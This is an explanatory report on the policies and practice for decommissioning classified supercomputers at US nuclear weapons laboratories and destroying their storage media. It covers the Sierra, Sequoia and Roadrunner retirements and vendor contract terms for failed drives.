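# Decommissioning classified supercomputers and destroying their storage media

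## Classified supercomputers and the rules for retiring them

Three laboratories design and maintain the nuclear weapons of the United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico design the nuclear explosives. Sandia National Laboratories, based mainly in Albuquerque, engineers most of the other parts, such as the arming and firing systems. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, and contractors run them day to day. The laboratories use some of the world's largest computers, several of them only for classified work, and replace these machines after about five to eight years. Decommissioning a classified one means switching it off, removing it from the building, and making sure that nobody who later obtains a part can read weapons data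 from it.

Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, weapon designers have relied heavily on simulation, along with non-nuclear experiments and records of old tests, to judge whether ageing warheads still work. A simulation might model the implosion of a warhead's core or the effect of a fire on the whole weapon. To run one, a scientist has to give the computer a description of the weapon, including its dimensions, its materials and how those materials behave under extreme pressure, so the input files can be as sensitive as the results.

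A warhead design from the 1960s would still work, whereas a war plan from that decade is now only of historical interest. Most government secrets fall under an executive order that makes declassification after 25 years the default, with exceptions. Data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons are instead classified as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, and they stay classified until the government decides to release them. The Department of Energy's *Administrative Change to DOE O 471.6 Admin Chg 2, Information Security* (2015) requires the laboratories to protect classified information "until it is destroyed or otherwise no longer classified", and a contractor that breaks the rules can face civil penalties. A disk that leaves a laboratory in 2026 may therefore have to withstand the recovery techniques of the 2050s, which is a large part of the case for grinding it up instead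 of erasing it.

### What the machine stores

A supercomputer is a collection of computers, called nodes, linked by a fast network. Each node has its own processors and memory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources* lists the hardware in the laboratory's computing centre as of March 2025. The largest machine, El Capitan, has 43,808 AMD processors and a peak speed of 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion operations a second. Jade, a far smaller cluster, has 2,688 nodes and 343 terabytes of memory, or about 128 gigabytes a node.

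Nearly all of that memory is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off. The common types are DRAM, which serves as main memory, and SRAM, which sits inside processors. Non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power. Examples include flash and the less familiar MRAM, which stores bits magnetically. Circuit boards usually carry some small non-volatile chips, so a node with no disk can still hold data when unplugged.

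Throughout its life, a supercomputer that runs weapons calculations repeatedly copies their working contents from volatile memory to non-volatile media. When thousands of nodes work on one problem for days, one of them is quite likely to fail before the end, and without a saved copy the whole calculation would have to start again. The program therefore stops at intervals and saves its state to storage as a checkpoint, which makes long simulations practical.

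Checkpoints and results go to a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many drives so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. Livermore mounts its file systems on several clusters, so the drives do not necessarily belong to any one computer. Sierra, a classified machine that Livermore has since retired, and its unclassified sister system Lassen had a combined file system capacity of 155 pebibytes, or about 175 petabytes. That capacity would require more than 17,000 drives of 10 terabytes each, for example.

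Besides its file systems, Livermore has an archive that runs on the High Performance Storage System, software that manages disk arrays and robotic tape libraries. The archive has hundreds of petabytes of media. Users' old results stay on tape after the computers that produced them are gone, so retiring a supercomputer can leave the largest store of weapons data in place. The laboratory has to deal with tape cartridges when they wear out or become obsolete, regardless of when it retires a computer.

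Livermore's centre also has hardware built for artificial intelligence, including three SambaNova systems and a Cerebras machine whose processor fills an entire silicon wafer. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run it. Training runs write checkpoints for the same reason that simulations do, and each checkpoint normally contains a full copy of the weights at that moment. A company that retires an AI cluster therefore has a similar problem to the laboratories, except that the data it must protect are weights rather than warhead data.

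### What counts as sanitizing a device

Sanitization means treating a storage device so that nobody can recover its data. How much this demands depends on whose definition one uses.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for civilian agencies, measures sanitization against the effort that an adversary might make, and sorts it into three grades:

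- To **clear** a device is to protect its data against ordinary recovery tools, the sort of thing a person could try from a keyboard. Overwriting the data is the usual way.
- To **purge** it is to defeat a laboratory with specialised equipment. A purged device may still work.
- To **destroy** it is to defeat the same laboratory and leave the medium unusable as well.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified systems and conducts electronic spying, has no such levels. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), also known as Policy Manual 9-12, defines sanitization as removing information so that no known technique or analysis can recover it, and the process must leave the device inoperable. Sanitization covers labels, markings and activity logs as well as the data. An overwritten disk that still works would not count as sanitized under NSA's rules,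 though NIST would consider it cleared. The manual is not entirely consistent about making devices inoperable, since it lets users sanitize DRAM by cutting the power, which does not damage the chip. Its definition is also limited to known techniques, so it does not guarantee protection against techniques invented later.

Sanitizing a device does not by itself make the debris unclassified. NSA also requires administrative declassification, in which the owner weighs the risk and decides that the remains of a properly sanitized device are now unclassified. Staff must keep guarding the metal particles until the owner makes that decision. NSA points out that this is unrelated to declassification in the ordinary sense. It changes the status of the debris only, so a warhead design once stored on the device remains as secret as before.

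The word "destroy" can mislead anyone comparing the two agencies' documents. In the tables of NSA's manual, it heads the column about sending the residue for disposal or recycling, by which time there is no usable device left.

### The Energy Department's own manual, 2008 to 2011

The Department of Energy used to write its own rules for sanitizing and destroying storage media. NNSA's *NAP-14.16, Clearing, Sanitizing, and Destroying Information System Storage Media, Memory Devices* (2006) covered the weapons laboratories, and the department's *Media Clearing, Purging, and Destruction (TMR-10)* (2007) followed. The fullest was the department's *Media Sanitization Manual* (2008), DOE M 205.1-6, which applied to the whole department and to contractors whose contracts included it.

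The manual listed approved processes for each kind of medium and set rules for handling. Once a site had no further use for a disk or tape from a classified system, it had to track and control the item until it destroyed it, and then document the destruction. A site could instead reuse a classified disk at a lower classification level, or even on an unclassified system, if it first carried out formal risk and cost analyses and justified the need, then purged the disk by overwriting it three times. It still had to track the disk to the end of its life. The site had to destroy any disk with bad sectors, which are damaged areas that software can no longer overwrite. After a round of purging, someone other than the person who did it had to check a random sample of at least 5 percent.

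The department did not allow a site to sell or donate a purged classified disk to anyone outside the department, however well the purge had gone. The manual defined purging as putting data beyond the reach of laboratory methods, so a purged disk should in theory have been safe to give away. The ban suggests that the department did not want to rely on that definition, or on every technician having met it, to protect weapons data.

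The Energy Department chose the methods in this scheme, and NSA played a modest part. Degaussers, the machines that erase disks and tape with a strong magnetic field, needed NSA certification. Sites could also use NSA's manual of the time as a supplement for classified media, but they did not have to.

The department cancelled the manual less than a year after its sites' deadline to comply, which it had moved twice before setting it at 30 June 2010. The Department of Energy (2011) issued Order 205.1B on 16 May of that year and replaced detailed requirements with what it called a risk management approach. Each part of the department would weigh threats against cost and mission, and follow guidelines from NIST and from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets security requirements for the government's classified and military computers. The department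 cancelled four other cybersecurity manuals at the same time.

The Department of Energy explained in the same order that cancelling a directive does not change a contractor's existing obligations, which remain in force until someone amends the contract. The 2008 manual may well have governed some laboratory work for a while after it was cancelled.

### What the department requires now

The Department of Energy (2019) approved Order 205.1C in May 2019 to replace Order 205.1B, and later replaced it with the current Order 205.1D (Department of Energy, 2024). Neither the main text of the current order nor its attachment on classified systems sets a method for sanitizing storage media or mentions NSA's Manual 9-12. The department states that the order does not make any technical or industry standard a required method.

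Under the order, the department designates all its classified systems as national security systems, a legal category that brings them under CNSS requirements. For Restricted Data, it also applies its own orders on information security, identifying classified information and controlling nuclear weapon data. Sites must encrypt stored data on national security systems unless the head of the agency grants an exception. This affects whether destroying an encryption key can substitute for destroying a drive. An authorization to operate that is about to expire can be extended by up to one year while the system's owners plan its disposal.

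NNSA's *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017) set up a risk framework for the weapons laboratories that incorporated NIST, CNSS and Energy Department requirements. NNSA has since replaced it with SD 205.1A, which it amended in April 2025.

Contractors run the laboratories, so the surest way to find out which of these documents bind a laboratory is to read its contract. The government amends its contract with Triad National Security, which operates Los Alamos, every few months. The January 2026 amendment from the Department of Energy (2026) lists SD 205.1A among the directives Triad must follow, along with the 2023 revision of the order on information security. An earlier amendment from the Department of Energy (2025) shows that Order 205.1D entered the contract on 1 October 2024, five months after the department approved the order.

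A contract of this kind lists directives by number and title but contains no instructions for handling a drive. The department leaves those to the cybersecurity plans that its component agencies and sites write, and the laboratories do not publish their procedures for classified media. Public records therefore give a good account of which directives apply to Los Alamos, but almost no detail beyond that.

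### NIST stops listing techniques

The Energy Department's orders rely on NIST guidance and don't include methods for sanitizing storage media. Until recently, NIST's guide to the subject, Special Publication 800-88, provided such methods for ordinary media, with practical advice in its December 2014 edition.

Revision 2 of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which NIST made final on 26 September 2025, replaced that edition. According to NIST's announcement of the revision (2025), the guide now helps an organisation set up a sanitization programme, with methods and controls that match the sensitivity of its information, rather than helping someone decide what to do with a particular device. It also covers matters such as how far to trust a vendor's built-in clear or purge function. NIST removed the details of techniques and tools, except for its advice on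 cryptographic erase, which it expanded. Cryptographic erase makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. For everything else, NIST recommends that organisations comply with IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for sanitizing storage), NSA specifications or another standard that they have approved themselves.

There is a good argument for the change. Storage hardware changes faster than NIST revises its guides, and eleven-year-old advice on a particular type of drive can be worse than none. But the change also removes a fallback for the weapons laboratories. An organisation with unclassified data can look for techniques in three places, while for classified data the obvious one is NSA.

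### NSA's manual and how far it reaches

NSA reissued Manual 9-12 on 19 February 2026. The manual covers routine sanitization for disposal or recycling and leaves emergencies, such as a site about to fall into hostile hands, to a separate CNSS instruction. The process has three steps:

1. **Sanitize.** Staff treat the device by a method that the manual approves for that type of medium. Where feasible they process devices in bulk and mix the debris.
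2. **Administratively declassify.** After verification and review under a separate NSA policy, the owner decides that the remains are unclassified.
3. **Release.** Only then may the remains go for disposal or recycling, and an information security officer can still specify otherwise.

The order of the steps matters. Running a drive through an approved machine is the first step, and the drive may not leave after that step alone. NSA's own offices must also ask the National Cryptologic Museum whether the device has historical value.

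The manual applies to "NSA/CSS elements, contractors, and personnel". (CSS is the Central Security Service, which links NSA to the codebreaking units of the armed forces.) Los Alamos is none of these unless it is doing work for NSA. The manual refers other people to their local security office for administrative declassification, and government contractors to the agency that oversees their security. For a weapons laboratory that agency is the Department of Energy, whose current order refers to CNSS. A laboratory employee could follow all these references without finding a method.

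NSA's requirements also reach the laboratories indirectly, most firmly through a federal regulation on equipment, which FindLaw reproduces. Where an NSA Evaluated Products List covers a method of destruction, only equipment on that list may be used to destroy classified information by that method. The rule took effect on 1 January 2011, with some allowance for older equipment. NSA keeps a separate list for each kind of medium, so in practice it decides which disintegrators and degaussers an agency can use. The rule probably also determines what laboratories use to destroy Restricted Data, even though that category arguably falls under the Atomic Energy Act and not the executive order on national security information, which the regulation implements. A weapons computer is likely to hold both categories, and a laboratory is unlikely to buy separate, unapproved equipment just for warhead designs.

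The other route is through a CNSS instruction that the Energy Department requires its sites to use when categorising classified systems. The instruction draws its security controls from NIST's general catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Under the catalogue's entry on media sanitization, which Crunchy Data's *MP-6* reproduces, NSA standards and policies govern classified media. This is about as close as the public documents come to requiring a weapons laboratory to follow NSA. But the statement about NSA appears in the discussion accompanying the control, where NIST explains requirements rather than imposing them, and it does not name Manual 9-12.

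The most reasonable reading is that the laboratories must use NSA-listed equipment for any method a list covers, that they are expected to meet NSA's standards for other methods, and that the Energy Department and NNSA can set stricter rules. If so, Manual 9-12 is the best public guide to what a laboratory probably does with a given drive. It is weaker evidence of what any laboratory has actually done, because a site can obtain exceptions.

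President Trump's memorandum NSPM-12, which reorganises the governance of national security systems, may shorten this chain. According to Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks*, it lets CNSS issue binding directives to everyone who operates such a system. Norris's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* adds that NSA gains advisory and emergency powers across the government and that officials have to remove duplicate and outdated policies. CNSS could use its new authority to impose NSA's sanitization rules directly on the weapons laboratories, which would settle a question the Energy Department has left to cross-references since 2011.

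## How Sierra, Sequoia and Roadrunner were retired

The laboratories do not publish their procedures for classified media, so the best evidence of what they do comes from the retirement of individual machines. Usable public records exist for three retirements, those of Sierra and Sequoia at Livermore and Roadrunner at Los Alamos. All three computers still worked and still ranked among the 25 fastest in the world when the laboratories switched them off.

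### Sierra, 2025

Sierra went into service in 2018 to run weapons simulations. LLNL's *Sierra* lists 4,474 nodes and 17,280 graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Each compute node had 256 gigabytes of main memory and 64 gigabytes attached to its GPUs. The machine took up 240 racks and about 7,000 square feet of floor.

Livermore started with the users' files. Livermore Computing's *Bulletin 590* announced that the centre would retire Sierra and two smaller systems at 8am on 30 September 2025, and their file systems at 8am on 3 November. During October, users could still reach their files through separate clusters that Livermore keeps for moving data. They had to make their own copies of anything they wanted to keep, either on another file system or in the archive. On 14 October, Gonsiorowski's *LC User Meeting* (2025) listed Sierra as retired and urged users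 to move their data as soon as possible.

The computer's drives kept running, with classified data on them, for nearly five weeks after it closed. They also served Tron and Vertex, two other clusters that used the same file system.

Livermore had followed much the same routine before. For a group of older file systems that had gone out of warranty, Livermore Computing's *Technical Bulletin #522* set a six-week period of restricted access. For the first two weeks, users could read files from the usual clusters but not write any, and staff would kill any job that held up the change. For the other four, users could reach the files only through the data-moving clusters. *Bulletin 491* advised users of an earlier set of classified file systems to leave unwanted files where they were, because there was no need to delete them.

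That advice makes sense if the drives are going to be destroyed. Deleting a file usually removes the entry that points to it and leaves the contents on the disk, so having users delete their files would add almost no security. But it also means the drives probably still hold years of old results when they reach the destruction stage.

This account of Sierra's dismantling comes from an early 2026 WIRED report. By the time it was retired, Sierra was getting no new parts. Staff shut down the compute nodes and network switches first and the management nodes, which control and monitor the others, last. They tested the cooling water and drained it. Then they manually removed the lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire in a shredder.

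What happened next depended on the part:

- **Boards and processors** went offsite for coarse industrial shredding.
- **Flash memory** ended up as powder.
- **Magnetic drives** stayed on site for degaussing, which has no effect on flash.

SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* describes the same treatment of the batteries, boards and flash, but it draws on the WIRED report and so is not independent confirmation. It dates the shutdown to October, whereas Livermore's own notice gives 30 September. Livermore may have closed Sierra to users on that date and cut the power some days later.

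Livermore evidently sorted the parts by whether they retain data without power. It let boards and processors leave the site before anyone shredded them, which suggests that it no longer regarded them as holding classified data. That is reasonable for main memory and processor memory, which are volatile. But circuit boards also carry small non-volatile chips, and a coarse shredder can leave a chip the size of a fingernail intact. The approach is safe only if somebody has first found those chips and either removed them or established that they never held anything sensitive. Livermore has not published how it does this.

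### Sequoia, 2020

Public sources describe the Sequoia computer well but contain very little about its drives. IBM delivered the machine in 2011, and it ran unclassified science at first. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) reported that NNSA moved it to classified weapons work in April 2013.

Livermore switched Sequoia off on 31 January 2020 and planned to dismantle it over the next few months, according to HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020). Sequoia had 98,304 nodes in 96 racks. Each node had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 1.6 petabytes, and the system came with 55 petabytes of disk storage. If Livermore used 3-terabyte drives, a common size at the time, it had more than 18,000 of them.

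There appears to be no public account of how Livermore destroyed Sequoia's drives. The lab presumably degaussed them, as it did Sierra's five years later.

### Roadrunner, 2013

Roadrunner was the first computer to pass a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second. It cost $121 million, according to *End of the line for Roadrunner supercomputer* (Bryan, 2013). Los Alamos used it for five years and switched it off on 31 March 2013.

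In a release that the Los Alamos Daily Post published as *LANL*, Los Alamos National Laboratory said that researchers would have about a month to experiment on Roadrunner before it was taken apart. They wanted to test ways of compressing memory contents, using an application relevant to weapons work, and better ways of routing data between nodes. Gary Grider, of the laboratory's high-performance computing division, said nobody could try such things while Roadrunner was busy with production work.

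Los Alamos also studies its old machines when it retires them. Paul Henning of the laboratory's computational physics division told HPCwire that staff examine everything from the memory and operating system to the physical condition of the hardware. The laboratory's materials scientists could study what five years of heat and wear had done to Roadrunner. This is useful engineering, but it complicates security. During a month of experiments, a classified machine is still running without its normal workload, and any part that goes to a materials scientist has to be tracked because it has left the main route to the shredder.

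A laboratory spokesman told Ars Technica that "a few selected items will be saved for historical purposes" but that most of Roadrunner's computing hardware would be shredded because the machine had done classified calculations for many years (*Once the world's fastest supercomputer, Roadrunner will literally be destroyed*). TechWell's *World's Fastest Supercomputer Goes Obsolete after Five Years* (2013) also reported that most of the 296 racks would be shredded.

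These were statements of intent, made within days of the shutdown. They do not show what Los Alamos eventually did, which items it saved, or how it treated disks as opposed to processors. Ars Technica asked whether the laboratory could destroy the memory and storage but spare the processors, and had no answer when it published. It speculated that the parts might be too closely integrated. It gave Roadrunner's storage as 1.1 million terabytes, which is almost certainly an error, since that is about six times the combined storage of Sierra and Lassen a decade later.

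### Why retire a computer that works?

Supercomputers are retired partly because their hardware fails. Engineers describe the failure rate of a large population of parts with a "bathtub curve". The rate is high at first, while parts with manufacturing defects fail, then stays low for several years, and rises again as the remaining parts wear out. Rob Neely, who directs weapons simulation and computing at Livermore, said that Sierra had not reached the final rise but was approaching it.

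A rising failure rate is especially disruptive to calculations that use thousands of nodes. Livermore let a single job on Sierra use up to 2,048 nodes for up to 24 hours. If each node failed once every five years on average, a job of the maximum size and length would have about 1.1 failures per run. Doubling the failure rate would raise that to 2.2, and the machine would spend more of its time saving checkpoints and repeating lost work.

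Spare parts get scarcer at the same time. IBM and Nvidia had both stopped making the chips in Sierra, and IBM no longer supported the machine's version of the operating system. Roadrunner's support contract with IBM had also expired, and IBM had stopped making the Cell processor it depended on, a relative of the chip in the PlayStation 3. Henning said that Los Alamos had set a lifetime for Roadrunner when it bought the machine, after considering maintenance, power, licences and the chances of an upgrade.

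Electricity was another reason to retire Sierra. Its successor, El Capitan, is about 19 times as fast and draws up to 35 megawatts against Sierra's 11, so it does about six times as much computing per unit of energy. Livermore was not short of power, since an upgrade had raised the building's capacity to 85 megawatts, according to LLNL's history of its computing centre. But it had little reason to keep paying for Sierra's electricity once it had El Capitan.

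Energy use is a poor explanation for Roadrunner's retirement, however, even though Bryan reported that Los Alamos had replaced it with something more energy efficient. TOP500's *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age* gives its power draw as a little over 2.3 megawatts. Cielo, which took over some of its work, drew nearly 4 megawatts for a speed of 1.4 petaflops. Roadrunner exceeded one petaflop on the standard benchmark, so it seems to have done more computing per watt than Cielo. Cielo was easier to program than Roadrunner, whose Cell chip required scientists to rework their codes extensively. Livermore's history describes using Roadrunner for weapons work as "unsustainably taxing", though Livermore is a sister laboratory that had chosen a different design.

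Livermore retired Sequoia mainly to free floor space. It announced on Twitter that it had had eight good years with the computer, "But we need the floor space for El Capitan." Livermore expected El Capitan in 2022, but it arrived in 2024, about four years after the lab gave up Sequoia, which was then the twelfth-fastest computer in the world.

Supercomputers nevertheless stay in service longer than they used to. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said in ITPro's *The long goodnight* that a decade ago it made sense to replace a supercomputer roughly every three years. Chips now improve more slowly, and the average age of large machines has risen to five or six years. A weapons laboratory therefore retires machines less often, but has more years in which individual drives fail and have to be handled separately.

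### What happens to unclassified machines

A retired supercomputer is hard to give away, whatever it has been used for. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, did unclassified science and was still the twelfth-fastest computer in the world when Oak Ridge shut it down in August 2019. *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020), published by OLCF, the centre that ran Titan, explains why nobody else took it. Titan used 4 to 6 megawatts and needed three separate cooling systems, and few institutions could have supplied the power or the cooling. Taking only part of it made little sense, because someone who wanted five of its cabinets could probably buy one new cabinet that did the same work, said Paul Abston, the data centre manager.

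Cray, the manufacturer, took Titan back. Eight of its employees spent 23 days moving 430,000 pounds of equipment, which filled 15 lorries bound for a recycling plant in Dallas. Workers there took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the pieces. The plant shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs to recover the gold and platinum, and sold only the memory for reuse.

Titan's processors were shredded because they were worth more as scrap, not for security, so the shredding of Sierra's boards and processors does not show that Livermore thought they might contain secrets. The memory is a better test of whether security was the reason, because Titan's memory had resale value. Los Alamos planned to shred most of Roadrunner, and none of the reports on the three classified machines mentions anyone selling their memory.

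Resale has become more common since Titan. Mark Parsons of the University of Edinburgh told ITPro that the supplier of a big system normally keeps the right to dispose of it, and that customers often get the hardware more cheaply as a result. HPE, which now owns Cray, told ITPro that it had found new uses for 98 percent of one recent supercomputer and 90 percent of another. HPE sells this service and supplied the figures itself. They presumably count individual items, so a cable may count as much as a processor. A laboratory that has to destroy its hardware gives up any discount or resale value it could otherwise have had.

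Federal agencies have a standard process for disposing of computers they own outright. According to GCN (2016), an agency that no longer needs a computer can offer it through GSAXcess, the government's system for transferring surplus property. If nobody wants it, it usually goes to what GCN calls the wood chipper. Sometimes the public can buy a machine too. *Pssst… Wanna Buy An Old Supercomputer?* (List, 2024) reported that the government put Cheyenne, a Wyoming supercomputer used for climate and weather research, up for auction online in 2024.

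Classification affects the disposal of storage less than that of a machine's other parts, because owners often destroy storage even where no rule on classified data applies. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), an unclassified Energy Department centre in California, has typically sent its old disks to firms that grind them up. Its deputy for operations, Jeff Broughton, told Route Fifty (2015) that NERSC has no high-security data and does this out of "an abundance of caution". OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes how Oak Ridge likewise shredded Alpine's drives.

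### Reusing Los Alamos clusters

The best comparison with Roadrunner is Cerrillos, a smaller computer of the same design that Los Alamos used for unclassified research. The laboratory took both offline in 2013. Roadrunner was to be shredded, while 448 of Cerrillos's blade computers went to Pittsburgh, where Carnegie Mellon University built them into a teaching and research cluster called Narwhal. According to Carnegie Mellon's *New Computing Cluster at Carnegie Mellon Traces Lineage to Los Alamos' Roadrunner* (2014), the Energy Department lent the equipment, which contained about an eighth of Cerrillos's processor cores, for at least two years. The university bought more than 400 new magnetic disks for it, so the blades may well have arrived without disks.

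Narwhal followed a larger project, PRObE (the Parallel Reconfigurable Observational Environment). The National Science Foundation gave $10 million to the New Mexico Consortium, Los Alamos and three universities to build a research centre out of the laboratory's old clusters, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *National Science Foundation funds Computer Systems Research Center*. Researchers could have a thousand nodes to themselves for days or weeks and replace any of the software. Some of the hardware was later passed on again. University of New Mexico's *LANL donation adds to UNM supercomputing power* describes a retired Los Alamos machine that the university received through PRObE and that was about 20 percent more powerful than any other system the university still had.

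A badly cleaned computer would have posed an especially great security risk in the hands of PRObE's users, because they were experts in how such systems work and had full control of the hardware, including any small memory chips the previous owner had forgotten. It therefore matters whether any of the clusters had been used for classified work.

Public statements indicate that the Los Alamos machines reused in PRObE had not done classified work. Carnegie Mellon's announcement describes PRObE as built with "open/unclassified computers" that the Energy Department had decommissioned, and Los Alamos also describes the plan as a way to reuse its open systems. These statements cover the machines' status when the laboratory gave them up, but they are less conclusive about earlier use, because a computer can move between unclassified and classified work. Both Sequoia and Roadrunner began with unclassified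 science and later moved to weapons work.

A move in the other direction would be worrying, but there is no public evidence of one for any PRObE machine. Neither statement gives the history of each cluster, however. Lightning's history would be the most useful to check. *A New Community Resource for Experiments at Scale* (Gibson, Grider and colleagues, 2010) named Lightning as the machine that Los Alamos was giving to the project. Gibson, Grider and colleagues presented that plan in November 2010, when the Energy Department's 2008 ban on donating purged classified disks still applied.

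## Keeping failed drives instead of returning them to the vendor

Drives start to fail soon after a supercomputer goes into service, and a big file system can lose several a week. Staff remove them during routine repairs, so a laboratory has to decide what to do with failed drives long before it has a plan for decommissioning the machine.

### How a warranty return can leak data

Most owners of computer hardware return failed parts to the vendor. When a customer reports a fault, the vendor ships a replacement, often before the broken part has arrived, and usually bills a customer who keeps the broken part. The vendor or the original manufacturer then tests the returned part, and may repair it and supply it to another customer. Supercomputer owners receive such parts too. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5 System* (2024), which describes what the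 laboratory wants in its next large weapons computer, allows the vendor to make repairs with new or remanufactured components.

For a drive, this means sending a device full of data to a company whose technicians will try to repair it. The customer would normally wipe it first, but the drive has to carry out the wipe itself. A hard disk with a dead circuit board, motor or read head can't do this, even though the platters that hold the data may be undamaged. Commercial data-recovery firms routinely fit such disks with a working board or a set of heads from the same model and copy the contents. Similarly, the controller in a solid-state drive (SSD) can fail and leave the flash chips intact. Someone can then unsolder the chips and read them, although many controllers scramble or encrypt what they write, which makes the data much harder to interpret.

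Operators often replace a disk when it begins to report errors but still accepts an overwrite command. The overwrite will miss any bad sectors, which is presumably why the Energy Department's 2008 manual ruled out overwriting for such disks.

A single drive from a parallel file system holds only pieces of the largest files, but a piece may be a megabyte or more. A small file can fit entirely on one drive, and the input file that describes a weapon could well be small. Encryption, which the department now generally requires, protects data better than splitting files across drives does. However, it is hard to check on a dead drive that the encryption was working, and this check is less necessary if the laboratory keeps the drive.

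### Failed parts in the laboratories' everyday clusters

CTS-2, the second Commodity Technology Systems contract, has some of the clearest public terms on failed parts. The three weapons laboratories buy their everyday clusters through it. Dell won the contract, which was worth at least $40 million, according to Nextgov's *Dell to Provide $40 Million Boost in Supercomputing Performance* (2021). The clusters range from 100 to more than 2,000 nodes.

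Livermore ran the competition in 2020 for all three laboratories. Its draft statement of work provided that "failed FRUs or nodes (except for nonvolatile media) will be returned". An FRU, or field-replaceable unit, is a part such as a drive or board that technicians swap whole. The exception for nonvolatile media reverses the usual warranty arrangement for drives, and bidders wanted to know what else it covered.

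LLNL (2020) defined non-volatile media as anything that can store user or system information. It listed SSDs and hard disks, and said the term might also include motherboards, network cards, RAID controllers (which make a group of drives behave as one) and baseboard management controllers (small computers that let staff manage a node remotely, even when its main processors are off).

One bidder asked whether the rule applied only to user data and not to factory-installed code. LLNL replied that it was concerned about system configuration, passwords for the management controllers and related data. This information might help an intruder who had already got into a classified network to go further, which seems a good enough reason to keep it from leaving the site on a faulty board, even though it would not reveal a warhead design.

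The answers lead to roughly the following treatment:

| Failed part | What it may keep without power | Can it go back to the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module | No user data | Yes |
| Motherboard or network card | Settings and passwords | Only with the laboratory's approval |
| RAID controller | Settings, and on some models recently written data | Only with the laboratory's approval |
| Hard disk or SSD | User data | No, under the draft's exception |

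For the parts in the middle rows, the laboratory first needs a statement of volatility, in which the manufacturer lists a product's memories and states whether each keeps data without power. If a part keeps data, the vendor can propose a way to clear it, which the laboratory's security staff must review and approve.

LLNL told bidders that it preferred to return as many parts as its security procedures allowed, and that it had done so successfully before. A processor board can cost many times as much as a disk, so the laboratories have good reason to check each model of board to see whether it can be returned.

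The question covered any component that holds user data, so the answer about clearing, taken literally, would also allow drives to be returned to the vendor. That would rarely help, because a drive has to work before anyone can clear it, and most of the drives in question have failed. NSA's definition of sanitization would also rule out returning a classified drive in working order.

These terms are good evidence of the laboratories' approach but weaker evidence of what Dell agreed to, because LLNL described the statement of work as a draft for bidding and planned to negotiate the final version with the winner. *Amendment 04* (Ward, 2020) revised only the section on total cost of ownership, so the exception for non-volatile media probably remained at least until bidders submitted their proposals.

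The published answers also do not distinguish between classified and unclassified clusters. Livermore expected Dell's technicians to need only the badges it gives to uncleared people. Each laboratory controls its own security plan, and any of them could be stricter about parts from a classified cluster. The laboratories committed to approving the same statements of volatility so that the vendor would not have to argue with each of the three separately about every component.

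### The next large machine at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory wants the vendor of ATS-5, the planned replacement for its Crossroads supercomputer, to keep enough parts on site for two weeks of normal repairs, plus spare nodes equal to at least 1 percent of the machine. For a machine the size of Crossroads, which has 6,144 nodes, that would be about 61 spares. The vendor initially sizes the stock from its own estimates of how often each part fails. If parts fail faster than that, the vendor has to enlarge the stock at its own expense.

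Sp ​ares kept on site let staff repair the machine without sending anything away or waiting for a delivery, which makes it easier to keep failed drives. Unclassified sites ask for spares too, so stocking spares is not in itself a security measure. NERSC (2024) asked for the same two weeks of parts and 1 percent spare nodes for NERSC-10, an unclassified machine in California. OLCF wanted a month of parts for OLCF-6, its unclassified machine at Oak Ridge. The laboratories asked for only a week of parts under CTS-2.

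Staffing differs more clearly between classified and unclassified machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory plans to put ATS-5 in areas that require a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest, and expects the vendor to obtain clearances for its on-site support staff. Uncleared US citizens may help install the machine if the vendor pays for security escorts. Some Oak Ridge users also work with sensitive data, including health records and export-controlled data, but OLCF asks only that vendor staff with privileged access be "US Persons", a category that normally includes permanent residents.

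The contracts also differ on what happens to the drives when the machine is removed. NERSC asked bidders to offer a removal service, with storage media "wiped or destroyed" to the satisfaction of the University of California, which runs the centre. The Los Alamos request uses almost the same wording but does not offer wiping as an option. The vendor must destroy the media to the satisfaction of Triad, the laboratory's operator, or return them if Triad asks.

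That wording does not specify where or how the vendor would destroy the drives. For a classified machine, the vendor would presumably do it on site with NSA-listed equipment, as the federal rule on destruction equipment implies. Los Alamos may also decline the service and destroy the drives itself, because the service is a priced option. None of the document's technical requirements is mandatory, and the laboratory treats them as a basis for negotiation.

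The end-of-life clause does not cover drives that fail while the machine is in use. The maintenance terms require the vendor to replace them but contain no rule about who keeps the old ones. Los Alamos could set one in the final contract or in its site security plan. The laboratory very likely keeps the failed drives too, since it would make little sense to destroy every drive that lasted until the end but let those that failed earlier go back to the factory.

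### Finding the fault without taking the part home

Manufacturers want failed parts back to learn why they failed, as well as for their resale value. If many drives fail in the same way, engineers will want to open a few of them, but they can't examine the ones a customer keeps.

Los Alamos National Laboratory makes up for some of this by having the vendor supply a diagnostic cluster, a small stand-alone system with its own racks, network and storage. Technicians can use it to test suspect nodes and check that spare nodes work. They may not put a suspect part back into the main machine just to see whether the fault recurs, but they can try it in a test system if the laboratory agrees. The vendor's specialists are available by telephone and email.

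Los Alamos also wants the system to record every hardware failure and replacement over its lifetime. An engineer at the factory could learn a good deal from this record without handling the parts. It might show that one model of drive was failing far more often than the others, or that most of the failures were in one hot rack. The laboratory would presumably have to review a classified machine's record before releasing it.

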